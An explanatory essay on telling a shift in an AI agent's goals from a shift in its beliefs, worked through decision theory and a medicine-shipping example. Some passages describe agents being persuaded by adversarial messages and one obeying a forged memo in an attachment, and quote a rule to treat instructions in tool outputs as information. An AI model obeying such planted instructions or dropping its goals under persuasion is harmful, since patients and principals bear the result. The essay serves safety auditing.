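# Telling a shift in an AI agent's goals from a shift in its beliefs

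## What goals and beliefs are, and how each can shift

An AI agent is a program that acts over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Most current agents run on a language model, a neural network that produces text. They browse the web, write and run code, and book flights with little supervision. Almost everything an agent learns about its task reaches it as text, and text can change what it does next. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) measured how far agents drift from an assigned goal, such as maximising profit, under adversarial pressure. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) found that persuasion on an unrelated topic can change how an agent later does its task.

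An agent that changes course after reading something may have changed its beliefs and be pursuing the same goal by other means, or it may have adopted a different goal. Safety depends on both the agent's goals and its beliefs. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates this with a delivery drone that can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even a drone with the friendly goal will set the pizza down in traffic if its map labels a highway as the delivery address. Someone who sees only a drone landing on a highway can't tell whether the goal or the map is at fault.

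### Policies, beliefs and utilities

An agent's history is everything it has seen and done so far. Its policy is the rule that gives its next action, or its probabilities over actions, for every history it might have. A persuasive message is one more item in the history. If a language model's internal numbers stay fixed, as they normally do after training, its policy is the same before and after the message, because the policy already covered how the model would react. A goal shift is therefore a change between the goal one would attribute to the agent before the message and the goal one would attribute to it afterward, not a change in its policy. A belief shift is the same kind of change in the beliefs one would attribute to it.

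A belief is the probability an agent gives to a state of the world or to an effect of its actions. What the agent values for itself, and not for the sake of something further, is its terminal goal, and the plain word "goal" means this. Decision theorists write it down as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. (Researchers who train agents by trial and error speak of a reward function.) Beliefs and utilities meet in the expected utility of an action *a*:

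EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*

An action's expected utility is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of how much the agent values the outcome times how likely it thinks the action is to bring it about. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the view that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine its choices as standard, though not undisputed.

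Philosophers disagree about whether the words "goal" and "belief" refer to anything in an agent, even when the agent is a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes psychological realists, who take a utility function to stand for something real, such as strength of desire, from formalists, who take it to be only a convenient way of representing preferences. Levine borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" and argues that talk of goals is increasingly a useful way to describe and predict AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. This is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. If two pairs of goals and beliefs fit all of an agent's preferences equally well, a strict formalist will say that there is no fact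 about which pair the agent has, while a realist will say that there is one, though it may be hard to discover.

### The medicine batch

Take an agent that decides whether a batch of medicine leaves the factory. Shipping is worth +10 if the batch is clean and −40 if it is contaminated. Holding the batch back is worth 0 either way. The agent puts the chance of contamination at 10%, so shipping scores

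0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5

which beats 0, and it ships.

The units are arbitrary. Doubling all three numbers, or adding 100 to each, leaves the agent's choices the same, so a change of scale does not count as a change of goal. Holding lies four-fifths of the way from the worst outcome to the best, and rescaling doesn't change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how to read such a figure. Here it means that the agent is indifferent between holding and a gamble with an 80% chance of a clean shipment and a 20% chance of a contaminated one. So this agent ships as long as it puts the chance of contamination below 20%.

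Now suppose the agent reads a persuasive message that describes, at length and with photographs, what a contaminated batch from another factory did to patients on a hospital ward. The agent then holds back its own batch.

On one account, the message changed the agent's belief but not its goal. The agent took the story as evidence that contamination is more common than it had thought, and raised its estimate of the probability from 10% to 30%. Shipping now scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5.

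On the other account, the agent still puts the probability of contamination at 10%, but how much it cares about the outcomes in each case has changed. Outcomes in the contaminated case now count three times as much, so −40 becomes −120. Outcomes in the clean case count 7/9 as much, so 10 becomes about 7.8. Holding stays at 0, and shipping scores 7 − 12 = −5. Economists call a utility function state-dependent when the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world in which it occurs.

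| | Chance of contamination | Worth of shipping a clean batch | Worth of shipping a contaminated batch | Score of shipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the message | 10% | +10 | −40 | +5 |
| After a belief shift | 30% | +10 | −40 | −5 |
| After a goal shift | 10% | +7.8 | −120 | −5 |

The factors are the new probabilities divided by the old, 30/10 and 70/90, and they make the two sums agree term by term as well as in total. A cruder goal shift would have been enough for this one choice. If the clean batch stays at +10 and the contaminated one falls from −40 to −140, the sum is 9 − 14, which is again −5.

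Economists who study how people are persuaded face the same distinction. In *Persuasion*, a survey of research on advertising, campaigning and fundraising, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) sort models into belief-based ones and preference-based ones, in which a message affects behaviour independently of beliefs. In one experiment they cover, researchers randomly varied the letters a South African lender sent to its customers. Including a picture of an attractive woman increased loan take-up roughly as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. The picture seems to provide no information about the loan. Even so, DellaVigna and Gentzkow do not treat such cases as clear evidence of changed preferences, because an apparently uninformative feature may still work as a signal, or may steer attention and so affect the beliefs people form. The photographs of the hospital ward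 raise the same difficulty.

### What else could have changed

A held batch has possible causes besides these two, and the one most often mistaken for a goal shift is a change in an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues only because it believes that it serves a terminal goal. In the online essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a man's sister has pneumonia. He assigns her survival a utility of 1 and her death 0, and he believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without. Giving her the drug has the higher expected utility, 0.9, so he chooses it. If he became convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her. He would then say he wants the opposite of what he wanted before, but his utility function would not have changed. This is easy to miss in English because "I want to give her penicillin" and "I want to save her life"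 use the same verb.

The factory agent may likewise have spent months writing "get the batches out" in its own notes when its actual goal was for patients to recover. If the message convinces it that another supplier has already stocked the hospital, it no longer has a reason to hurry. Anyone who had recorded its goal as "ship batches" would wrongly conclude that the goal had shifted, when only the agent's belief about the hospital's supply had changed.

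A message can also change what the agent is able to do. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from persuasion. In its example, a bot deceives John, who has back pain, into buying an addictive painkiller. His wife Ann then takes the pills out of the closet, and John stops taking them. The bot changed John's beliefs, whereas Ann removed an option, which the paper calls regimentation. A message can also add an option. Suppose it gives the factory agent access to a laboratory test that never misses contamination but lowers the score by 1. Testing first, and shipping only a clean batch, scores 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. That beats 5, so the agent holds the batch while it waits for the result, even though its probability and utilities haven't changed. Or the message may just make the agent worse at its job. *Persuasion Propagation* cites earlier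 findings that unnecessary text in a model's context can degrade its performance, and an agent that miscalculates may hold a batch for reasons unrelated to contamination or patients.

Then there is the rule that turns beliefs and utilities into a choice. Maximising expected utility is only one such rule. Another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. Start from the worst outcome and add the improvement that the better outcome would bring, but weight that improvement by r(*p*), a function of its probability *p*, instead of by *p* itself. For shipping this gives

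−40 + r(0.9) × 50

If r(0.9) is 0.9, the result is +5, as before. If the agent turns cautious and gives a 90% chance a weight of only 0.7, the result is −40 + 35 = −5, so it holds the batch even though its probability is still 10% and its utilities are still +10 and −40. People can disagree about whether such caution is part of an agent's goal. Someone who would give up a lot to avoid ever being responsible for a poisoning seems to be stating a value. Buchak's theory keeps the attitude to risk out of the utility function, so it would class this as a change in the agent's decision rule, though others might call it a change in goal.

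Finally, most commercial agents act on behalf of a person or firm, called their principal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Suppose the factory agent's goal is to do what its principal wants, and the message appears to come from the head of quality control, who wants everything held. The agent holds everything because its belief about a person's wishes has shifted, so questions about contamination would not reveal the shift. The belief may also be false. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on an early version of those rules, quotes a rule that models must by default treat instructions in quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information, not as orders. An agent that obeys a forged memo in an attachment has misjudged who may instruct it, but from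 the outside it looks much like an agent that has adopted the forger's goal.

### Why a guarantee needs the distinction

Suppose a regulator wants an assurance that no message can turn the factory agent against patients. A promise that no message will change the agent's behaviour would be harmful, because the agent ought to hold the batch when the evidence calls for it. By Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the agent is correct to move from 10% to 30% if it would expect such a message about 3.9 times as often with a contaminated batch as with a clean one. A laboratory report on this batch could easily pass that test, but a lurid story about another factory probably could not. An agent that stays at 10% whatever it reads will sooner or later ship contaminated medicine despite having a laboratory report of the contamination. Similarly, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting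 and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that training language models only to resist persuasion helped them hold out against wrong answers but destroyed their ability to accept right ones.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expects an intelligent agent to routinely change its subgoals as it learns new information, but to have a reason to protect its final goals (his term for terminal ones), since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it with a deal. They would be wrong to trust it if the next message could delete that goal, and the regulator is in the same position. If a sufficiently eloquent text can make the agent stop caring about poisoned patients, inspecting its goal today gives no assurance of what its goal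 will be tomorrow, and giving it better information will not help.

Persuasion research makes a similar distinction when it asks whether persuasion leaves the audience better or worse off. DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that if persuasion works only by changing beliefs, a simple model implies that a rational audience is never worse off for being exposed to it. When persuasion works by changing preferences, its effect on welfare is harder to evaluate. One reason is that somebody has to choose whether to judge the outcome by the old preferences or the new ones. That choice is easier for the factory agent, because the regulator cares about the goal it inspected.

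An agent whose goals were guaranteed could still act unsafely. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the values the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom needed to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. It also requires the model's safe disposition to withstand attempts to convince it that harmful behaviour is justified. The batch example shows why a stable goal may not be enough for this. Suppose the true chance of contamination is 40%, but a forger convinces the agent that it is 5%. The agent calculates the value of shipping as 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−40) = 7.5, so it ships. At the true odds, shipping is worth −10. The agent ships with its goal unchanged, and on average four in ten such batches reach patients contaminated.

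## What single choices can and cannot show

In the medicine example, a belief shift and a goal shift each led the agent to hold the batch. If the agent's decisions are all choices among bets, no number of them can show which shift happened.

In decision theory, a bet is an act whose result depends on a state of the world that the agent doesn't control. Shipping is a bet that the batch is clean. Holding also counts as a bet, even though its result is 0 whether or not the batch is clean.

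### Trading probability against utility

Let p(*s*) be the probability the agent gives to state *s*, and u(*s*, *a*) the worth to it of what act *a* brings about in that state. Then

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*s*) × u(*s*, *a*), summed over all states *s*

Probability and utility enter this sum only as a product. So take any other set of probabilities p′(*s*), as long as p′ is zero in exactly the states where p is, and define new utilities by

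u′(*s*, *a*) = u(*s*, *a*) × p(*s*) / p′(*s*)

Multiplying u′ by p′ gives back p(*s*) × u(*s*, *a*) for every state and act, so all the expected utilities and choices stay the same. The two goal-and-belief pairs are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same behaviour. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, points out that even someone who knew all of an agent's preferences among acts could not tell which of the two beliefs it held. The agent's beliefs are non-identifiable from such data, however much of it is collected.

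The goal-shift numbers for the medicine batch came from this formula, which in that case multiplies every value in the clean state by 7/9 and every value in the contaminated state by 3. Suppose the agent gets a new option, sterilising the batch before it ships, worth +6 if the batch was clean and +2 if it was contaminated. The agent with the new belief scores this option at 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. The agent with the new goal values the two outcomes at about 4.67 and 6, so it scores the option at 0.9 × 4.67 + 0.1 × 6, which is also 4.8. The two scores will match for any other option too.

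Further choices can rule out some explanations. In the cruder goal shift, the clean shipment stays at +10 and the contaminated one falls to −140. Suppose that everything else in the contaminated state also counts 3.5 times as much as before. Insurance that cuts the original loss from 40 to 24 would then separate this agent from the one whose belief rose to 30%. The agent with the new belief scores an insured shipment at 7 − 7.2 = −0.2 and holds, while the one with the cruder goal shift scores it at 9 − 8.4 = 0.6 and ships. But an agent with the old goal and a 28% belief in contamination would also ship, and would match the cruder goal shift on every other bet. More choices narrow down the products of probability and utility, but they never show how much of each product comes from probability and how much from utility.

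All the equivalent pairs predict the same choices among acts, so someone who only wants to predict those choices doesn't need to know which pair is correct. Tsakas reports an early view among theorists that the ambiguity is not a real problem for this reason. It is a problem for a manufacturer that wants to use the agent's estimate of contamination to decide whether to recall batches already in hospitals. If the manufacturer assumes that the agent's goal is unchanged, it will infer an estimate of 30% from the held batches, when the agent's estimate may still be 10%.

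### How Savage obtained a unique probability

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived a single probability function from an agent's preferences among acts. He compared bets that offer the same prize on different events. If an agent would rather bet on rain than on snow when the prize is the same, it presumably thinks rain is more likely.

This inference requires the prize to be worth the same in both cases, an assumption that two of Savage's postulates are meant to support. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2017) examines both. Under the third postulate, an agent that prefers one outcome to another must keep that preference whichever event occurs, except for events in which it doesn't care what it gets. Under the fourth, its preference between bets on two events must stay the same when the prize changes. Together with Savage's other postulates,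 these imply that there is a utility function that depends only on the outcome, u(*o*), and exactly one probability function that goes with it. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann reached the same result with simpler mathematics by letting acts pay out in lotteries with known odds, like spins of a roulette wheel.

A state-independent utility leaves only one possible probability for each state. If the original utility is u(*o*) in every state, the exchange turns it into u(*o*) × p(*s*) / p′(*s*). This is the same in every state only if the ratio p(*s*) / p′(*s*) is too. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the ratio must be 1, and p′ equals p.

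Applying Savage's method to the factory agent requires a prize that the agent could receive whether or not the batch is contaminated, such as an extra hour of computing time. Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting the hour if the batch is contaminated and getting it on a spin of a wheel that wins 30% of the time. Savage's method then gives a 30% belief in contamination. But an agent with a 10% belief would also be indifferent if the hour were worth about 3.9 times as much to it when the batch is contaminated, perhaps because it could use the time to warn hospitals. (The 3.9 is the ratio of the factors 3 and 7/9.) Savage's method assumes that the hour is worth the same either way, so any goal shift of this kind will show up as a belief shift.

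Choices can partly test the assumption that an agent's utility is state-independent. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, separates the claim that some state-independent utility fits the agent's preferences from the claim that this utility is the agent's actual one. Choices among acts can refute the first claim but can't test the second.

### Aumann's objection and Savage's reply

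Aumann himself later objected to the assumption in correspondence with Savage, which was published in 1987 and begins with Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. His example is a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, the man is a surgeon called Mr. Smith, and Baccelli asks whether his bets on the operation would reveal his professional opinion of her chances.

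Suppose he thinks she is as likely to survive as to die, but would enjoy money only half as much without her. A dollar that he wins if she survives adds 0.5 × 1 to his expected utility, and a dollar that he wins if she dies adds 0.5 × 0.5. He therefore bets like a man who values money equally in both cases and thinks she has a two-thirds chance of surviving. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so an observer can't tell from his choices that two-thirds is not his real estimate.

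The error can be much larger. In an example that Tsakas adapts from Aumann's, a woman believes her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If a dollar were worth the same to her whether or not he recovered, this would mean that she thought he had a 90% chance of recovering. Her choice fits her actual belief of 10% if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well enough to share it as when he is paralysed. That factor is extreme, but no choice among such bets can rule it out.

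In another of Baccelli's versions, Mr. Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that money would mean nothing to him. He therefore never gives up anything for a prize that depends on her dying, and anyone using Savage's method would conclude that he thinks her death impossible. This is the version to worry about in a safety audit, because an agent that no longer cares what happens when a batch is contaminated makes the same bets as one that is certain no batch is ever contaminated.

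Some state-dependence can be detected from choices. Suppose the wife's death would make Mr. Smith cautious, so that the utility of *x* dollars became √*x* instead of *x*, and again let her chances of survival be even. He can bet either on her death or on an event that has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she survives. For a $100 prize he bets on the event, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a $9 prize he bets on her death, since 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The size of the prize changes which bet he prefers, which violates the fourth postulate, so an observer could discover from the bets alone that no state-independent utility fits him.

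According to Tsakas, Savage conceded that the objection was serious but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". He also proposed describing the outcomes more fully. Under that description, Mr. Smith wins either $50 with his wife alive or $50 with his wife dead, and nobody should expect these to be worth the same to him.

That is surely true of Mr. Smith, but Baccelli shows that including the wife's fate in the outcomes creates a problem for Savage's theory, which requires preferences over all acts, including any act that yields the same outcome in every state. One such act would yield "$50 and she survived" even in the states where she died, and no one can offer Mr. Smith that bet. Baccelli also objects that the new description makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition, although insurance economists routinely assume that the worth of money depends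 on a person's health.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, show that it isn't clear what it would mean for a prize to be worth the same in every state. Their example uses two currencies. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 200 in another, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first state and winning a dollar in the second. An observer who takes dollars to have constant worth concludes that the agent thinks the states equally likely. But the agent is also indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second, so an observer who takes yen to have constant worth concludes that the agent gives the first state a probability of two-thirds. Both observers have a state-independent utility that fits their data perfectly, but they disagree about the agent's belief because they chose different units.

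Without that assumption, according to Baccelli, choices show only that the agent gives some probability above zero to any event in which it cares what it gets. They don't even show that the agent thinks contamination is less likely than not. Economists have devised methods that recover more by adding something to the ordinary bets, such as hypothetical preferences or bets on a related event with known odds. Whether the agent has an actual belief to recover, beyond a number in a formula that fits its choices, is a separate philosophical question.

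### Desirability in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory

The problem may lie in Savage's division of a decision into states, acts and outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this division in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), using a theory that rests on a theorem proved by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. The desirability V of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true. "Shipped and contaminated" and "shipped and clean" are separate propositions, so the theory doesn't need to assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. But it needs more than choices as evidence, because the agent must also rank "the batch is clean" against "the batch is contaminated", and nobody can offer it those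 as options.

Even this richer ranking doesn't determine the probabilities. Given one pair P and V that fits, another is

P′(*X*) = P(*X*) × (cV(*X*) + d)

V′(*X*) = (aV(*X*) + b) / (cV(*X*) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d such that ad − bc is positive, cV(*X*) + d is positive for every proposition, and the new probabilities sum to 1. The new desirabilities rank all propositions in the same order as the old ones.

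Suppose the factory agent has not yet decided, and gives itself an even chance of shipping. The P and V columns below show its original figures. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = −0.04 and d = 1.1 gives the figures in the other two columns.

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship, and the batch is clean | 0.45 | +10 | 0.315 | +14.3 |
| Ship, and the batch is contaminated | 0.05 | −40 | 0.135 | −14.8 |
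| Hold | 0.50 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

With the original figures, the chance that a shipped batch is contaminated is 0.05 out of 0.50, or 10%. With the new figures, it is 0.135 out of 0.45, or 30%. The desirability of shipping rises from 5 to about 5.6 and stays above that of holding. The 10% and 30% chances are the two beliefs from the original example, and a complete ranking of the propositions in the table can't show which one the agent holds.

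The freedom here is narrower than in the exchange between probability and utility. The factor that multiplies a proposition's probability depends only on how desirable the proposition is, so two equally desirable propositions keep their relative odds. If desirability has no upper or lower limit, the freedom disappears, because only c = 0 keeps every probability positive. An observer who assumes that an agent's values are unbounded in both directions can therefore recover its beliefs, but this is a strong assumption to make about any agent.

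### What a reversal within one state rules out

Choices can still show that a change of belief is not the whole explanation. Take two acts, *a* and *b*, that lead to the same result in every state except *s*. The difference between their expected utilities is

EU(*a*) − EU(*b*) = p(*s*) × [u(*s*, *a*) − u(*s*, *b*)]

because the other states cancel. A change in p(*s*) makes the difference larger or smaller. It can't turn a positive difference into a negative one. If the agent strictly preferred *a* before a message and strictly prefers *b* after it, the expression in brackets has changed sign, so the utilities have changed.

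The simplest case is one in which the agent knows the state. Suppose a laboratory confirms that a batch is contaminated and the agent accepts the result. Before the message, the agent holds such a batch, because holding it is worth 0 and shipping it is worth −40. If the agent ships such a batch after the message, a new estimate of how common contamination is cannot explain the change, because the agent knew the batch was contaminated in both cases. As long as "contaminated" covers everything that matters to the agent, its goal has shifted.

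Only a full reversal of preference shows that an agent's goals have shifted. An agent that used to prefer *a* and is now indifferent may just have stopped believing that *s* is possible, since a p(*s*) of zero removes the difference between the options. The reversal also has to be between the agent's preferences before and after the message, in the same state. Preferences that differ between two states don't show a shift, because the agent may have had both all along. In another version of Baccelli's case, for example, Mr. Smith would renounce worldly things if his wife died, so he has always preferred $100 to nothing if she lives and nothing to $100 if she dies.

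Lotteries make the test finer. Suppose that a contaminated batch could also go to a disposal firm, an outcome the agent values at −10. Before the message, the agent is indifferent between disposal and a lottery with a 25% chance of shipping and a 75% chance of holding, because 0.25 × (−40) = −10. A change in the probability of contamination multiplies all the values in the contaminated state by the same factor, so the indifference point stays at 25%. If that point has moved to 60%, the agent's utilities have changed, even though it still ranks holding first, disposal second and shipping last.

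But these tests would all miss the goal shift in the original example. It multiplied the value of every outcome within a state by the same factor, so the rankings and points of indifference within that state stay the same. An auditor who finds no reversal has checked what the agent prefers when it knows the batch is contaminated and when it knows the batch is clean. The auditor still doesn't know how the agent weighs harm in one state against benefit in the other, which determines whether it ships the batch when it isn't sure.

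Choices among bets can sometimes prove that an agent's goal has shifted, but they can never prove that it hasn't, because a change of goal alone can always explain them. Suppose that an agent's choices after a message fit the probabilities q(*s*) and the utilities v(*s*, *a*). We can explain them without any change of belief by keeping the old probabilities p(*s*) and giving the agent the utilities v(*s*, *a*) × q(*s*) / p(*s*). This is the same exchange as before, and it works whatever the agent did. The formula fails only where p(*s*) was zero, but the agent's earlier choices would fit equally well if it had given that state a positive probability and, like the devastated Mr. Smith, been indifferent to what happened in it.

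### Hidden consequences

Even the proof of a goal shift depends on how the observer describes the situation. In the earlier example, the message the agent received before knowingly shipping a contaminated batch might have said that the hospital ward had run out of the medicine and that patients would die without it.

The value of 0 for holding assumed that the hospital had other stock. Suppose holding is worth −100 if the ward has none, and shipping a contaminated batch is still worth −40, since it harms some patients and saves others. Before the message, the agent gives a 1% chance that the ward is empty, so holding scores −1 and the agent holds. After the message, it gives a 60% chance, so holding scores −60 and the agent ships. Its goal has not changed. An observer who lists only "clean" and "contaminated" as states sees a reversal within one state and reports a goal shift. If the list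 includes "contaminated, ward stocked" and "contaminated, ward empty", the reversal disappears, because the agent would hold in the first state and ship in the second, both before and after the message.

The test works only if each state settles everything the agent cares about in the results of each act. Savage meant states to be this complete, but the observer and the agent may list different states. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, illustrates this with Savage's example of a man finishing an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. Savage lists two states, good and rotten, but Karni points out that this assumes inspection is infallible. If the cook thinks an egg could pass in the saucer and fail in the bowl, or the reverse, there are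 four states. Whether the extra two count as possible depends on what the cook believes.

The laboratory test of the medicine batch is also an inspection. A message that convinced the agent that the laboratory was faking its results would also make it ship a batch that tested positive, believing the batch was clean. The observer would then be wrong to say that the agent knew the batch's state.

Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020), in *States and Contingencies*, warn that specifying states fully enough to resolve all uncertainty can undermine our ability to observe the preferences that the theory starts from. A complete state for the factory agent would specify how much stock the ward has, whether the laboratory is honest, what a regulator will do next month and anything else that affects patients. No one can present the agent with such a state and watch what it chooses.

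An observer can still rule out the hidden beliefs that seem most plausible. If the agent might be shipping because it thinks the ward is empty, the observer can show it the ward's stock records and offer the choice again. If the agent accepts the records and still ships, it must have some other reason. Each detail settled this way leaves fewer beliefs that could explain its choice.

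## What longer sequences of actions can and cannot show

Each bet in the medicine example ended as soon as the agent chose. An agent working in a factory makes long runs of connected choices: it orders a test, waits for the result, ships or holds the batch, and turns to the next one. Many of these steps only make sense as preparation for later ones, so they can offer clues about what the agent is trying to bring about. Months of such records do narrow down the explanations, but only for an observer who already knows a good deal about how the agent thinks.

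### Counting the unknowns

Researchers usually describe such an agent with a Markov decision process, which has a set S of states, a set A of actions, and three other parts. The reward r(*s*, *a*) is what the agent gets for taking action *a* in state *s*. The transition probability p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance that state *s′* comes next, and "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ and so on. It acts on the probabilities it believes, even if they are wrong, so here p stands for its beliefs and r for its goal.

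Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, tries to recover an agent's reward function from its policy. Economists have a parallel method called dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used Google Maps data. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the routes it recommended were 16–24% better. Any reward function that leads to good routes is enough for recommending them, but telling whether an agent's goal has shifted requires the agent's actual reward function, which is harder to recover.

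Suppose there are ten states and four actions. A complete record of behaviour gives the observer the policy π(*a* | *s*) and nothing else. The four action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so three of them are free, and the policy contains 30 independent numbers. The explanation contains many more. There are 40 combinations of state and action, each with its own reward. Each combination also has ten transition probabilities, nine of them free, which makes 360. With the discount factor, the total is 401. In general:

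Unknowns: |S||A| + |S||A|(|S| − 1) + 1

Free values in the policy: |S|(|A| − 1)

Rawat and Rust count slightly differently, which gives 431 here, because they include only three rewards per state but treat all ten transition probabilities as free. With either count, a longer record lets us measure the same 30 numbers more accurately but doesn't give us any new ones.

To see what the 30 numbers reveal, assume that the agent is noisily rational, so that it takes better actions more often but never rules any out. In suitable units,

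log π(*a* | *s*) − log π(*b* | *s*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, *b*)

Q(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + β Σ p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) V(*s′*), summed over all next states *s′*

where V(*s′*) is the total the agent expects from *s′* onward. Probability and utility entered a single bet as a product. Here the immediate reward and the expected future enter as a sum, and the policy reveals only differences between such sums. An agent that keeps ordering tests may get something out of testing, or it may expect the tests to lead to something it wants.

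As with single bets, a change of goal alone can explain whatever an agent does after a message. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward r(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a* | *s*) fits any noisy policy perfectly. With that reward, V is 0 in every state, so the agent's beliefs and patience drop out of the formula. A change of belief alone can't always explain what the agent does. When the agent is about to take its last action, there is no future for p to describe, so a message that reverses its preference between shipping and holding at that point must have changed r.

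Economists make up the shortfall with assumptions. One is rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual frequencies. This removes all 360 transition probabilities from the unknowns. If the observer also knows the discount factor, only the 40 rewards are unknown, but there are still only 30 numbers to determine them. Assuming the reward of one action in each state, for instance that holding is always worth 0, removes the ten excess unknowns. Rawat and Rust warn that if this "anchor" is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though they fit the behaviour perfectly.

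Researchers can also assume the goal and infer the beliefs. In a study that Rawat and Rust cite, Anderson and colleagues did this for professional tennis players. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then inferred each server's beliefs about how serve direction affects the chance of winning. Assuming the goal is reasonable for tennis, but for an agent that has just read a persuasive message, it rules out a goal shift. Assuming rational expectations also limits the analysis, because it rules out a false belief.

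### Reward shaping

When the observer knows the agent's beliefs and discount factor, the ten missing numbers have a precise form. Take any function h that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward with

r_h(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + βE[h(*s′*)] − h(*s*)

where E is the average over the next states the agent expects. The agent now receives a bonus for moving to a state with a high h and pays it back on leaving. Over a long run, the bonuses and repayments cancel, until all that remains is −h(*s*₀) for the starting state. Every policy's score changes by that same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell called this potential-based reward shaping in 1999.

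Suppose the factory agent has the laboratory test from before, which costs 1 and never misses contamination. The agent expects 90% of batches to pass, and a batch that passes gets a certificate. The result arrives one step later, and β is 0.9. Setting h to 10 for a certified batch and 0 for everything else turns the original rewards into the shaped ones.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
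| --- | --- | --- |
| Test a waiting batch | −1 | +7.1 |
| Ship a waiting batch untested | +5 | +5 |
| Hold a waiting batch | 0 | 0 |
| Ship a certified batch | +10 | 0 |
| Hold a certified batch | 0 | −10 |

An agent with the original rewards scores testing at −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.1. An agent with the shaped rewards gets 7.1 from the test itself and nothing afterward. Both test every batch and ship the ones that pass. Testing is an instrumental goal for the first agent, a means of shipping clean medicine, while the second values testing for its own sake. As long as their beliefs stay the same, no record of their actions will show which is which.

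Now both agents read that a faulty reagent is making the laboratory reject most clean batches, so that only 30% will pass. Testing is now worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.7 to the original agent, which is less than 5, so it ships without testing. The shaped agent still gets 7.1 from testing and keeps testing. An auditor who had wrongly attributed the shaped rewards to the original agent would have expected it to keep testing too, and would report a goal shift when it stopped, even though only its belief had changed.

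Suppose the agent is rewarded for the result of the test and not for testing, with 8 for a pass and −1 for a fail. Its average reward from a test is 7.1 when 90% of batches pass and 1.7 when 30% do, so it stops testing when the original agent does. Rawat and Rust note that the 1999 definition also attaches the bonus to each individual transition. Goals that differ only by that kind of shaping lead to the same behaviour whatever the pass rate, but they can lead to different behaviour if the agent becomes less patient. With β at 0.5 and a 90% pass rate, testing is worth 3.5 to the original agent, which ships untested, while the agent rewarded for passes still gets 7.1 and tests. An observer can therefore recover more of an agent's reward by watching it under several sets of conditions.

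### When the observer doesn't assume rationality

All of this assumes that the agent pursues its goal well, apart from some noise, as did the proof that a reversal of preference within one state reveals a goal shift. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They had people in mind, whose choices depart systematically from rationality, but their theorems apply to any policy.

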